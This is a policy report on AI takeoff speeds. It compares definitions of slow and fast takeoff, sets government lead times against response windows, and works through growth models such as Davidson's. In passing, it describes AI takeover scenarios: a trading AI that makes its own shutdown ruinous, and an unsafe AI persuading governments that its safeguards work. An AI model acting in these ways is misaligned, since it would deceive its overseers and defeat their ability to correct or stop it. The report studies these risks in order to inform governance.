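# Smooth or slow: whether governments can keep up with a continuous AI takeoff

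## What a takeoff is, and the two questions about its speed

An artificial intelligence (AI) takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Authors differ on where it starts and ends. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) gives the classic meaning of takeoff speed as the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence, and warns that both terms are slippery. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, uses AGI to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, and superintelligence to mean systems that substantially exceed people in virtually all kinds of thinking.

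People usually call a takeoff slow or fast, and the two words have come to cover two different questions. One is whether capability rises smoothly or in jumps, and the other is how long the rise takes. The researcher Paul Christiano popularised "slow takeoff" to mean mainly a smooth rise, which can still be over quickly. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says its writer long took the phrase to be about calendar time, and predicts that policymakers will misread it in the same way. A commenter there adds that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another.

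### Capability, doubling time and continuity

An AI system's capability consists of which tasks it can complete, how hard they are and how often it succeeds. Capability has no natural unit, so anyone describing its growth has to choose a measure. Some researchers use the share of exam questions a model answers correctly. Others use the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

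Doubling time is the time a measured quantity takes to double. Sarma and colleagues report that the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Such growth is easy to underestimate. With a constant doubling time of seven months, a quantity grows a little more than threefold in one year and about 380-fold in five.

Continuity means progress comes in many small steps on a stated measure, so the recent trend predicts the next step. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* describes it as a path roughly in line with what an observer would have extrapolated from past progress. A jump, or discontinuity, is a single advance equal to many months of progress at the earlier rate.

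A continuous rise in capability can be arbitrarily steep. *Continuity Assumptions* illustrates this with two cliffs, one a vertical step and the other a slope so steep that it looks like a step from far away. Only the slope is continuous, but a person who walked off either would notice little difference. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* says that an AI takeoff still counts as continuous if the gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI is short, so long as no sudden jump occurs. Calendar speed, the number of days, months or years that a given rise in capability takes, is therefore separate from continuity.

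Progress can even be smooth on one scale and abrupt on another. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, assumes that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. It does not assume that they grow smoothly over calendar time, because AI may do a growing share of the work of building better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Research effort would then shoot up, and even if each unit of effort still brought the usual amount of progress, capabilities might well make a large jump in a short time.

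When a takeoff begins is a separate question, which forecasters call "timelines". A commenter in the LessWrong discussion compares two ways of bringing an ice cream cake to a party. The train is faster than the car but arrives at five o'clock, while the car arrives at two. The cake melts on the way, so travel time matters more than arrival time. A takeoff can likewise begin late and be short, or begin soon and be long.

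### Two invented paths

Suppose two AI technologies start at a capability of 1 on some agreed measure. The first, on Path A, doubles in capability every four months without jumping. The second, on Path B, stays at 1 for three and a half years, quadruples in a single day, and then stays at 4.

Path A doubles three times a year, so it grows by a factor of eight each year. It reaches 8 after one year, 64 after two, 512 after three and 4,096 after four. Path B ends the four years at 4, a level that path A reached after eight months. Path A, the smooth path, is therefore also the faster one, and it ends about a thousand times higher than path B.

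Path B's jump is still enormous by one common measure. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. Path B made no progress before its jump, so by this measure the jump equals infinitely many years. A jump can therefore be very large relative to the earlier trend and leave capability at a modest level.

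The doubling time of path A is close to some estimates for real systems. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire cites two studies that estimate that leading models' capabilities have doubled about every four months since 2024. He calculates that the best models at the 2028 US presidential election would be 250 times more capable than those of 2026, which is about eight doublings. That figure is meaningful only for the measure of capability used, since a model that can handle tasks 250 times as long might not be 250 times as useful or as dangerous.

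Smooth or jumpy, slow or fast: the answers to the two questions combine in four ways.

| | Slow on the calendar | Fast on the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| **Smooth** | Small steps over decades. The trend gives notice, and there are years in which to use it. | Path A. The trend gives notice, but there are only months in which to use it. |
| **Jumpy** | Path B. The jump comes without notice, and a long pause follows. | Several jumps within a year or two, without notice and with hardly a pause. |

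A takeoff can be both smooth and fast, which is easy to miss when smooth takeoffs are called "slow". The textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, treats "fast continuous takeoff" as a separate case. The term usually means growth whose rate increases. Path A is milder, since its growth rate stays fixed.

The LessWrong post goes further and tentatively argues that smooth takeoffs would be faster on average. On this argument, early AI helps build later AI throughout a smooth takeoff and the gains accumulate, whereas in a sharp takeoff developers do not seriously apply AI to AI development until near the end. A commenter objects that a smooth takeoff could take longer if the small early gains do not compound until late. The argument is a reason to doubt that smooth takeoffs are slow, but it is too loose to show that they are faster.

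### The stages of public action

A government responds to a technology in stages. Officials have to notice a problem, and enough of them have to agree to act. The legislature then passes a law, an agency writes the detailed rules, and inspectors and courts enforce them.

Economists have long divided public action in a similar way. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism*, a Brookings paper on economic policy, quotes Milton Friedman on three lags: between the need for action and recognition of that need, between recognition and action, and between action and its effects.

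Any one stage can contain many steps. ATF, the US agency that regulates firearms and explosives, lists the steps for turning a statute into detailed rules, all of which come after Congress has passed the law and before enforcement begins. The agency drafts a proposal and approves it internally, and a White House office reviews the draft. The agency then publishes it, takes public comments for at least 30 days, revises the text in response and approves a final version.

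Much of the delay in government action has a purpose. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, grants in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that governments have grave powers and that it is usually best if they do not use them hastily. But he worries that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

### Lead time and response window

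An institution's *lead time* is the time it needs to go from noticing a problem to enforcing a rule. The *warning level* is the AI capability at which the institution starts to act, and the *danger level* is the capability at which acting is too late. The *response window* is the calendar time between AI reaching the warning level and reaching the danger level. A rule arrives in time if the lead time is shorter than the response window.

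Suppose that on path A a government starts to act when capability reaches 8, and that 64 is too late. Path A passes 8 after one year and 64 after two, so the response window is one year. If the lead time is three years, enforcement begins after four years, when capability is 4,096. To have the rule in force by the time capability reached 64, the government would have had to start a year before the path began.

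If the warning level is 2 and the danger level is 3, path B's single jump crosses both on the same day, leaving no time to respond, even though path B is by far the slower of the two. A low average speed does not guarantee time to respond if the progress all comes at once.

AI companies already work with levels of this kind. Google DeepMind (2024) defines "critical capability levels", the minimum capabilities a model would need to play a role in severe harm, and plans "early warning evaluations" to alert the company when a model approaches one. An update, Google DeepMind (2025), adds that the company applies safeguards before a model reaches such a level. For governments, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion proposes measuring the time from "wakeup", when senior officials grasp that AGI is coming, to the first AI systems that could together take over the world if they wanted to. The commenter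 points out that these endpoints also depend on who is in government and how well institutions could fight a rogue AI.

Governments can widen the response window by lowering the warning level, so that they act earlier. Amodei explains the drawback with the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are often hard to anticipate until it is too late to manage them easily. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 the form AI risks would take was still unclear, so a law passed then could have created pointless duties and missed the most important dangers. It was also hard to persuade most policymakers to act, because AI still looked mundane to anyone who judged it by what it could do at the time.

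### Why the distinction matters for governments

Law, licensing and audit all take time, and people often argue that a gradual takeoff will provide it. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition gives "people, policymakers, and institutions time" to understand what is happening and to put regulation in place. OpenAI also expected the final stages to go quickly even if the transition started slowly. Sarma and colleagues attribute a similar inference to proponents of the gradual view, who expect takeoff to last years and leave time to observe progress and adapt governance. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) makes the inference by analogy, suggesting that if AI follows a normal path, it may resemble electricity or computing, with regulation gradually taking hold.

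Views on continuity affect what companies do. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that OpenAI came to regard its 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, as "outsized caution" that stemmed from seeing AGI as a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disputes this account and argues that the staged release of GPT-2 was already an example of the gradual approach.

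*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes a good argument that smoothness helps. If capabilities follow a trend, developers can test their safeguards on present models and prepare defences for the next ones, without having to guard against arbitrarily powerful systems. Governments could use the trend in the same way and start work before the harm appears. But foresight helps only if they act on it, and the paper warns that there may be very little calendar time to react. It proposes using AI to speed up safety work, though it is harder to imagine a legislature doing the same.

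*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the problem as a gap, AI capability minus the capacity to control it. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control, even if capability never jumps. The paper cautions that a widening gap may still be small, and that safeguards that start out adequate may remain so. How much the gap grows depends on the difference between the two growth rates and how long that difference lasts.

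Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast by the standards of a parliament. Cotra notes that on the slow view, the world still goes from automated science to something unrecognisable within years. She suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI soon and a very long takeoff after it, or none at all. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano himself now predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI within six to twelve months, and calls for a pause. OpenAI's language has also changed, and its *Built for broad benefit* refers to coordinated action to slow frontier development when needed, so that safety and society's resilience can keep pace. On that view, people may have to slow development to give institutions enough time.

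This report examines evidence on whether the lead time fits inside the response window. It starts with the published definitions of slow takeoff, because they measure different things. It then covers growth models, tests of released models and evidence from inside AI companies, all of which bear on how smoothly and how fast capability rises. Adoption records show the pace of diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across firms, households and governments, which might leave institutions more time than capability alone suggests. Legislative and regulatory records supply the lead times. The report then covers case histories of rules on AI, and finally proposals to limit the speed of AI progress by rule.

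## Definitions of slow takeoff and what each tells a government

An official planning a law needs to know how many months remain and when to start counting. Researchers wrote most definitions of slow takeoff to settle arguments with one another, and few include either piece of information.

### Bostrom's three durations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom measured the time from when a machine reaches roughly human level to when it reaches strong superintelligence, which he defined as intelligence vastly greater than that of all humanity combined.

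According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue by the researcher Matthew Barnett, Bostrom expected a slow takeoff to give governments time to react and developers time to test increasingly powerful systems. In a moderate takeoff, a government would have to rely largely on the laws and agencies it already had. A fast takeoff would be over before a legislature could meet, so only safeguards already in place could help.

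Bostrom's moderate class is too wide for a government to plan around. Suppose a government needs three years to bring a rule into force and starts when the takeoff begins by Bostrom's definition. Takeoffs of two months and eight years both count as moderate, but the rule would take effect almost three years after the first had ended and five years before the second did.

It is also unclear when a takeoff begins. Tobias Baumann, another writer in Barnett's catalogue, argues that AI will probably surpass people in some fields well before others, so there may be no single moment when it reaches human level. AI could even become dangerous before it matches people in most fields. A commenter on the reading guide imagines a stock-trading AI that arranges its investments so that switching it off would ruin many powerful financial firms. Such a system would need great skill in one field but no general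 intelligence.

Bostrom himself thought a fast or moderate takeoff likelier than a slow one, though he did not rule out the slow one. He modelled the growth of machine intelligence as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make progress with a given amount of effort. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, because success would attract investment. It would rise faster still after the "crossover", the point beyond which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. He also thought recalcitrance might fall, for example because a human-level AI could quickly read the whole internet. The reading guide questions this, since developers would probably have used such easy gains already to reach human level. If Bostrom was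 right, though, a slow takeoff, the only class that gives institutions ample time, is also the least likely.

### Christiano's doublings of world output

Paul Christiano's 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds* defines takeoff speed by growth in world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year, rather than by elapsed time. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Any other takeoff is fast. Barnett adds the possibility of "no takeoff", in which world output never doubles within a year.

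A doubling over four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the world economy's current rate. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be an economic upheaval, and he expected its effects to be larger and to come sooner than those of a fast takeoff. He reasoned that a crude version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, and that a crude AGI would have almost as much impact as a good one. Before any AI could make the economy grow by 100% a year, a weaker AI would make it grow by perhaps 50%, probably years earlier. The most powerful systems would then arrive in a world that AI had already transformed, whereas people who expected a fast takeoff pictured a world much like that of 2018 until somebody suddenly gained an overwhelming advantage.

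Christiano thought the historical record supported his view, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The best counterargument he knew was that humans vastly outperform chimpanzees although the two species are closely related, so a slightly worse AGI might be nearly useless. He found the analogy weak because evolution did not select chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas developers would be trying to make even a crude AGI useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, his main opponent, expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. If Yudkowsky is right, economic statistics would give no warning.

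### The doubling test in numbers

AI might grow for years before it noticeably affects world output. *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on LessWrong, describes AI's part of the economy growing quickly from almost nothing while a much larger part grows slowly. Total output then barely changes until AI is close to transforming everything. Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI can do any work that people do, so total output is human output plus AI output.

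This example holds human output at 1 and multiplies AI output by a factor *g* each year. If AI output is *A* at the start of a year, total output doubles during that year when 1 + *gA* = 2(1 + *A*), which gives *A* = 1/(*g* − 2). When AI output triples each year, *A* is 1, so the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces as much as people do. When AI output multiplies by 2.5 each year, *A* is 2. In the table below, year 0 is the start of the first one-year doubling.

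| Year | AI output, tripling yearly | Total | AI output, growing 2.5-fold yearly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| −3 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 0.13 | 1.13 |
| −2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 0.32 | 1.32 |
| −1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

If AI output triples each year, the total grows by a factor of 1.98 in the four years before year 0. That is just short of a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast. If AI output grows 2.5-fold each year, the total grows by a factor of 2.85 over the same period, and the takeoff counts as slow. The boundary is a yearly growth factor of about 2.97, so a takeoff can count as slow even if AI output almost triples each year, doubling about every seven and a half months.

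Small changes in the assumptions can change whether a takeoff counts as slow. If human output grows by 3% a year, the same tripling of AI output multiplies total output by about 2.19 before the first one-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. Christiano included this background growth in his reply, so he treated threefold growth as roughly the dividing line.

The two paths would look much alike to a finance ministry. Suppose its officials take notice when annual growth first reaches 7%. That happens in the year ending at year −2 on the tripling path, and a year earlier on the 2.5-fold path. The officials would have two years' warning of the first one-year doubling in the "fast" case and three in the "slow" case, minus the time statisticians need to collect the figures.

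Those officials also could not learn early on that a takeoff was slow. If human output stays constant, AI must supply all the growth, so by the time total output had doubled over four years, AI would be producing at least as much as all the world's people.

The model leaves out complementarity, where people and AI working together produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone. Christiano expected complementarity to raise output earlier and so slow the takeoff. He saw perhaps a 30% chance that AI's trouble with long tasks would by itself create enough complementarity for an unambiguously slow takeoff. Another participant in the exchange thought complementarity was low enough to ignore, citing Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the steps that aren't sped up limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If people remain the slow step, automating the other steps adds little until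 AI can do everything.

The blog Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as the leading gradualist but reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In the LessWrong exchange he raised his estimate from 30% to between 40% and 50%, almost all of it on scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast. He added that whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast might depend on how one values AI's research on AI compared with other kinds of mental work. If so, the test would be hard for a government to use in planning.

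### Christiano's warnings in 2026

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Christiano saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening statement that November at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton organises, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover Christiano means that AI systems pursue their own goals and make the important decisions, and that people who want to stop them cannot. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped that governments would slow it down, but considered the risk exceptionally high even if they did.

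In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows development. He puts the risk of AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers take no precautions that would slow them much. He also doubts that risk assessment and governance are mature enough to detect problems as they start and respond properly. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin 2026) reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop their work on better algorithms now. According to Patel's summary of the interview, they should resume only once they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

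These percentages are one expert's judgements and are not based on a published model. They matter here because Christiano wrote the standard definition of slow takeoff. Suppose superintelligence arrives by late 2027 and world output begins to double yearly soon afterwards. A slow takeoff would then require a four-year doubling that began in about 2023 or 2024, but world output has grown far more slowly than that. Christiano's one-in-three scenario would therefore be a fast takeoff by his own 2018 test, unless the economy took years to respond to superintelligence. The takeoff might then still count as slow, even though the response window had closed long before.

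### Kokotajlo's point of no return

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues against economic tests in general. He proposes watching instead for the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That point could come when a dangerous system takes over, but he thinks it will probably come earlier, for instance when a company releases the system or finishes training it.

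Certain AI capabilities will speed up the world economy after some delay, and certain capabilities will bring about the point of no return after some delay. The capabilities and the delays may differ between the two cases, so anyone who treats economic growth as a warning of the point of no return has to show that both are roughly the same.

Kokotajlo gives several ways AI could become dangerous before it speeds up the whole economy. To speed up the economy, AI has to be cheaper than people in many jobs, and firms have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run could be far too expensive for that and still be the real power behind a political faction. An unsafe AI could help persuade governments that its safeguards worked and that the critics were paranoid, so it might not need to seize power. Or rival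 powers might keep their best AI research to themselves, so that little of it reached the market.

Kokotajlo also appeals to history. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, and by 1700 Europeans directly ruled much of the Americas and parts of Asia, before the Industrial Revolution had visibly accelerated world output. A commenter objected that growth was already unusual by then. By the commenter's figures, Britain's population grew 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast by historical standards, and 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported him less than he had thought. He also grants that the point of no return could coincide with faster growth or come years after it.

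The rest of his argument does not depend on the example. Making an economy grow takes far more physical construction than influencing a few decision-makers does. A finance ministry that waits for growth figures is therefore watching one of the slower effects of AI.

The doubling test also gives odd results on past data. Kokotajlo applied a longer version of it to world history for the research group AI Impacts, asking whether output had doubled over 1,200 years before it doubled over 300. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. But it had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then shrunk by 1300, so moving the window back a century meant that the episode did not technically count as a fast takeoff.

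For a government measuring the length of a takeoff, the point of no return is a better endpoint than a growth rate, because after that point a rule no longer helps. However, officials might recognise it only in hindsight, and Kokotajlo does not specify when to start measuring.

### Barnett's catalogue

Several of the other definitions that Barnett collected concern who gains power during a takeoff. In Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff", a single AI quickly becomes too capable for the rest of the world to control. The economist Robin Hanson rejects this and expects many projects to advance together. People have called his view "slow", yet he thinks AI could make the economy double in months. Eric Drexler expects many specialised AI services instead of one general system, and he expects the research economy as a whole to gradually improve itself. A regulator would have to watch a handful of laboratories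 if Yudkowsky is right, but a whole industry if Hanson or Drexler is right. That affects what a law should cover, but none of the three definitions specifies how long a government would have to pass it.

Barnett prefers the definition of slow takeoff as continuous takeoff, which lets officials check a new model against the trend when it comes out. This check works only if they use the right trend. Barnett notes that someone in 1800 who extrapolated from the previous century would have badly underestimated the next. If growth speeds up from one era to another, as Hanson believes, even a takeoff that looks gradual in hindsight could surprise people who relied on the old rate.

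Baumann proposes measuring how quickly autonomous AI systems come to account for a large share of world economic activity, which avoids having to say when AI reaches "human level". In the model above, AI's share rises from 10% to 90% in four years if its output triples yearly, and in about four years and ten months if its output grows 2.5-fold yearly. Under Christiano's test, the first path is fast and the second slow, even though they differ by only ten months, so Baumann's measure is more sensible here. To use it, statisticians would have to separate what AI does on its own from what people do with its help. Kokotajlo's objection also still applies, because AI might be dangerous while its share was small.

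Baumann also allows for measures of time other than calendar time. "Economic time" adjusts for the rate of economic growth, and "political time" for the rate of social change. Political time comes close to what a government needs, because whether three years is long enough depends on whether its parliament takes six months or five years to legislate. In practice, an official would have to convert political time back into months, by comparing the response window with the time a particular institution needs to act.

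### The 2024 dispute over the word "slow"

In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024), the LessWrong writer Raemon proposed replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp". He also found "soft" and "hard" acceptable, which have a longer history. He thought "continuous" and "discontinuous" were accurate but had too many syllables for people to keep using them.

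Calling a takeoff "smooth" rather than "slow" avoids implying that it will take a long time, but the word still gives some false comfort. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought it suggested progress steady enough for ordinary people to understand, track and control, when a smooth takeoff might look abrupt to them. The commenter suggested asking whether progress happens "externally", through the wider economy and research community, or "internally", as an AI improves itself out of sight. Raemon replied that this assumed too much about how a takeoff would work.

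A takeoff can also be slow relative to the people who learn from AI and use it, if they can understand each generation of systems and put it to work before the next one arrives. Software firms may manage that while a ministry is still writing its procurement rules, so the same takeoff can be slow for the firms and fast for the ministry. A government can find out whether its agencies are keeping up by asking them how far behind they are, but their answers won't give it a deadline.

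Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wanted to measure the time between named capabilities. He cares most about the time from the first AI that could be transformatively useful to the first that is far better than people in general. He also cares about the time from AI that can triple the output of research staff to AI that makes the best human scientists obsolete. He prefers this approach to Christiano's doublings because it separates what AI can do from how the world responds. If takeoff comes soon and better software alone drives it, Greenblatt does not expect world output to grow even 25% a year before AI is vastly superhuman.

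Raemon answered that "smooth takeoff" combined with "long timelines" might already express what Greenblatt wanted. A reply gave a counterexample in which superintelligence takes 10^34 computing operations to train and the first transformative AI takes about a third as many. Both might then be decades away but arrive only a year apart, with no jump in between. The timeline would be long and the takeoff smooth, yet a government would have only one year between the two systems.

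Greenblatt's approach measures the time between chosen capabilities in months, which an official could use if somebody can test for those capabilities. Tom Davidson's growth model also replaces "slow" and "fast" with actual lengths of time, as Astral Codex Ten's *davidson on takeoff speeds* explains. But a government can use the time between two capabilities to respond only if the first one prompts it to act. Officials may not notice when AI triples research output, especially if a company is using it only internally.

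Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion proposed measuring the time from officials' "wakeup" to AI able to take over. This avoids the problem by starting from the officials themselves. The commenter reasoned that unprecedented government action becomes possible only after wakeup, so planners need to know how much time is left from that point.

This definition comes closest to the response window, but its start and end are both hard to date. One minister may take AI seriously a year before the legislature does, and senior officials can agree before any law is in force. The end is uncertain because some people doubt that even superintelligent systems could take over. It may also be too late for planning purposes if a point of no return comes before takeover. To plan with this interval, a government would have to choose an observable capability to mark the start, decide in advance what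 it will do when a model reaches it, and set an earlier end point wherever lesser systems could do irreversible harm.

The table compares the definitions on three tests of whether an official could plan by them.

| Definition of speed | Can officials observe it in time? | Does it give months? | Does it start when institutions can act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: from human level to superintelligence | Doubtful, since AI may pass human level in some fields long before others | Only roughly; "moderate" covers anything from months to years | No. It starts at a level of AI, whether or not governments are ready |
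| Christiano: four-year doubling before one-year doubling | Only late; in the simple model, AI must first produce as much as people do | No. It gives the order of two doublings | No |
| Kokotajlo: arrival of the point of no return | Perhaps only in hindsight | Only once someone chooses a starting point | It leaves the start open |
| Barnett: progress in line with the past trend | Yes, if the measure is good and the trend holds | No | No |
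| Baumann: AI's share of economic activity | Partly, if statisticians can separate AI's work from people's | Yes, in calendar time | No, though political time allows for the pace of institutions |
| Raemon: smooth or sharp | Partly, from successive models | No | No |
| Speed relative to the people who use AI | Yes, within each institution | No. It compares two speeds | Partly, since it depends on what people can absorb |
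| Greenblatt: time between named capabilities | Yes, where tests exist and developers share the results | Yes | Only if the first capability prompts action |
| From wakeup to AI able to take over | The start, perhaps; the end, hardly | Yes, once someone fixes both ends | Yes, though laws still take time after wakeup |

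## Growth models: how a smooth rise can be over in months

Once a government has chosen a warning level and a danger level, simple arithmetic links its response window to the pace of AI progress. Suppose capability has to double *N* times to get from the first level to the second, and each doubling takes *d* months. Then

response window = *N* × *d*

A response that takes *L* months succeeds only if *N* × *d* is greater than *L*, where *N* is the number of doublings between the warning level and the danger level, and *d* is the doubling time in months. If the danger level is 64 times the warning level, for example, *N* is six. The window is then six years if the doubling time is one year, and two years if it is four months. A rule that needs three years to come into force would do so three years before the danger level is reached in the first case, and a year after in the second.

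A jump of *k* doublings removes *k* × *d* months from the window. In the example, a jump of two doublings removes a third of the window at either speed, leaving four years on the slow path and sixteen months on the fast one. The three-year rule still arrives in time on the slow path, but on the fast path it is late even without a jump. Calendar speed therefore matters unless a jump covers most of the distance between the two levels.

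Halving the warning level gives a government only one more doubling time to respond. If AI capability doubles every year, a government that needs three years can wait until AI reaches an eighth of the danger level. If it doubles every four months, the government has to start when AI is at 1/512 of that level.

An institution that trusts a forecast of smooth progress can start work *F* months before capability reaches the warning level, and it succeeds if *N* × *d* + *F* is greater than *L*. *F* is zero for a legislature that acts only after a visible accident. Officials who expected each doubling to take seven months would count on 42 months for six doublings, but would get only 24 if each took four months.

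### When each doubling takes less time

If AI speeds up AI research, the doubling time itself may shrink. Suppose each doubling takes a fixed fraction *r* of the time the previous one took. The total time for all remaining doublings is then

*d* + *dr* + *dr*² + … = *d* / (1 − *r*)

With a first doubling of six months and *r* at 0.8, every later doubling fits into 30 months.

| Doublings | Growth in capability | Months if every doubling takes six | Months if each takes 0.8 of the last |
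|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8-fold | 18 | 15 |
| 6 | 64-fold | 36 | 22 |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 60 | 27 |
| 20 | about a million-fold | 120 | 30 |

This path has no jumps. The second doubling takes 4.8 months and the third takes 3.8, so an observer would see the trend steepen slightly. A three-year rule would still miss the whole rise.

Acceleration also changes which precautions gain the most time. A society can raise the danger level, for instance by securing its computer networks against more capable attackers. Learning to withstand AI a thousand times more capable would raise it by ten doublings. That would add five years at a constant pace, but less than three months on the accelerating path if the level rose from ten doublings to twenty. Starting earlier gains more time, because the earlier doublings are slower. Lowering the warning level by one doubling gains seven and a half months,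 and lowering it by two gains almost seventeen.

No quantity can double forever, so real growth would hit some limit before the 30 months were over. Researchers who build growth models are in effect estimating whether *r* is below one, how far below, and for how many doublings it stays there.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson published an early and influential model of this kind in 2023 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His takeoff starts with AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends with AI that could readily automate all of them. AI at the starting point could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Davidson thought AI at the end point could very likely disempower humanity if it tried, so his interval resembles a response window with a rather late warning level.

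The model's central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. It is the product of algorithm quality, computing power per dollar, and the dollars a developer spends on its largest training run. Davidson's best guess was that the end point needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the starting point, or a little over thirteen doublings, though he found anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible.

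He then estimated how long developers would take to cover that distance. A simple calculation that left out any help from AI gave eight years, and modelling human investment more carefully raised this to twelve. Adding the feedback loop cut it to five. In that loop, AI that can do some research tasks speeds up work on algorithms and chips, which produces AI that can do more of those tasks, while a growing economy pays for larger training runs. The average doubling time fell from about eleven months to four and a half, with no jump in the model.

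Davidson ran many simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median takeoff took about three years, but one in ten took less than ten months and one in ten took more than twelve years. A range this wide is less useful to a government, which would have to prepare for both extremes.

Davidson expected the next step, from AI that matches human professionals to superintelligence, to take less than a year. Astral Codex Ten reproduces the rough calculation behind such estimates. If 20,000 researchers double the quality of AI software in two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years of work. Suppose a doubling takes a hundred times as much work, or four million researcher-years, by the time AI can do it. The computers that trained such an AI could run about 100 million copies of it, since running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Split evenly among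 the copies, the work would take about two weeks, and Davidson allowed a month.

That calculation assumes the copies can work in parallel without getting in each other's way. Davidson's full model includes a penalty for duplicated effort and a parameter for tasks that AI cannot do and that delay the rest. Astral Codex Ten found that extreme values of either one removed the explosive growth, but judged that such values did not match what economists observe elsewhere. Cautious assumptions also removed the explosive growth with those two parameters at their normal values.

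The model's main weakness is that it assumes the methods of 2020 could have produced human-level AI given enough computing power, and that capability rises continuously with research effort. Somebody who expects a new method to make computing power much less important will learn little from it. The model also leaves out shortages of data and delays in deploying AI, so it describes what AI could automate, not what firms have automated. Its dates are also outdated. Davidson's settings put human-level AI in the early 2040s, but computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected.

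### A feedback loop in software alone

Chip factories take years to build, which would slow a takeoff that depended on new chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) examined whether AI progress could accelerate without them. They start from AI that can do all AI research and development by itself. Such systems would find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more or better automated researchers, which would then find still better algorithms.

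Diminishing returns slow this loop because researchers find the easy improvements first. Whether progress still accelerates depends on the return to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the return is above one, each improvement speeds up research by more than enough to offset the difficulty of finding the next, so progress accelerates; if it is below one, progress slows. Eth and Davidson compared the recent rate of software improvement with the growth in the number of researchers and concluded that the return is probably above one. If so, the first fully automated systems might produce much better ones within months.

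The return *R* can be converted into the fraction *r*. In the simplest case, research effort grows in step with software efficiency and no effort is duplicated, so each doubling of efficiency takes *r* = 2^(1/*R* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table uses a first doubling of six months.

| Return to research | Each doubling compared with the last | Months for ten doublings | Months for all doublings |
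|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8% longer | 87 | no limit |
| 1 | the same | 60 | no limit |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | 49 | 135 |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 26 | 29 |
| 2.52 | 34% shorter | 17 | 18 |

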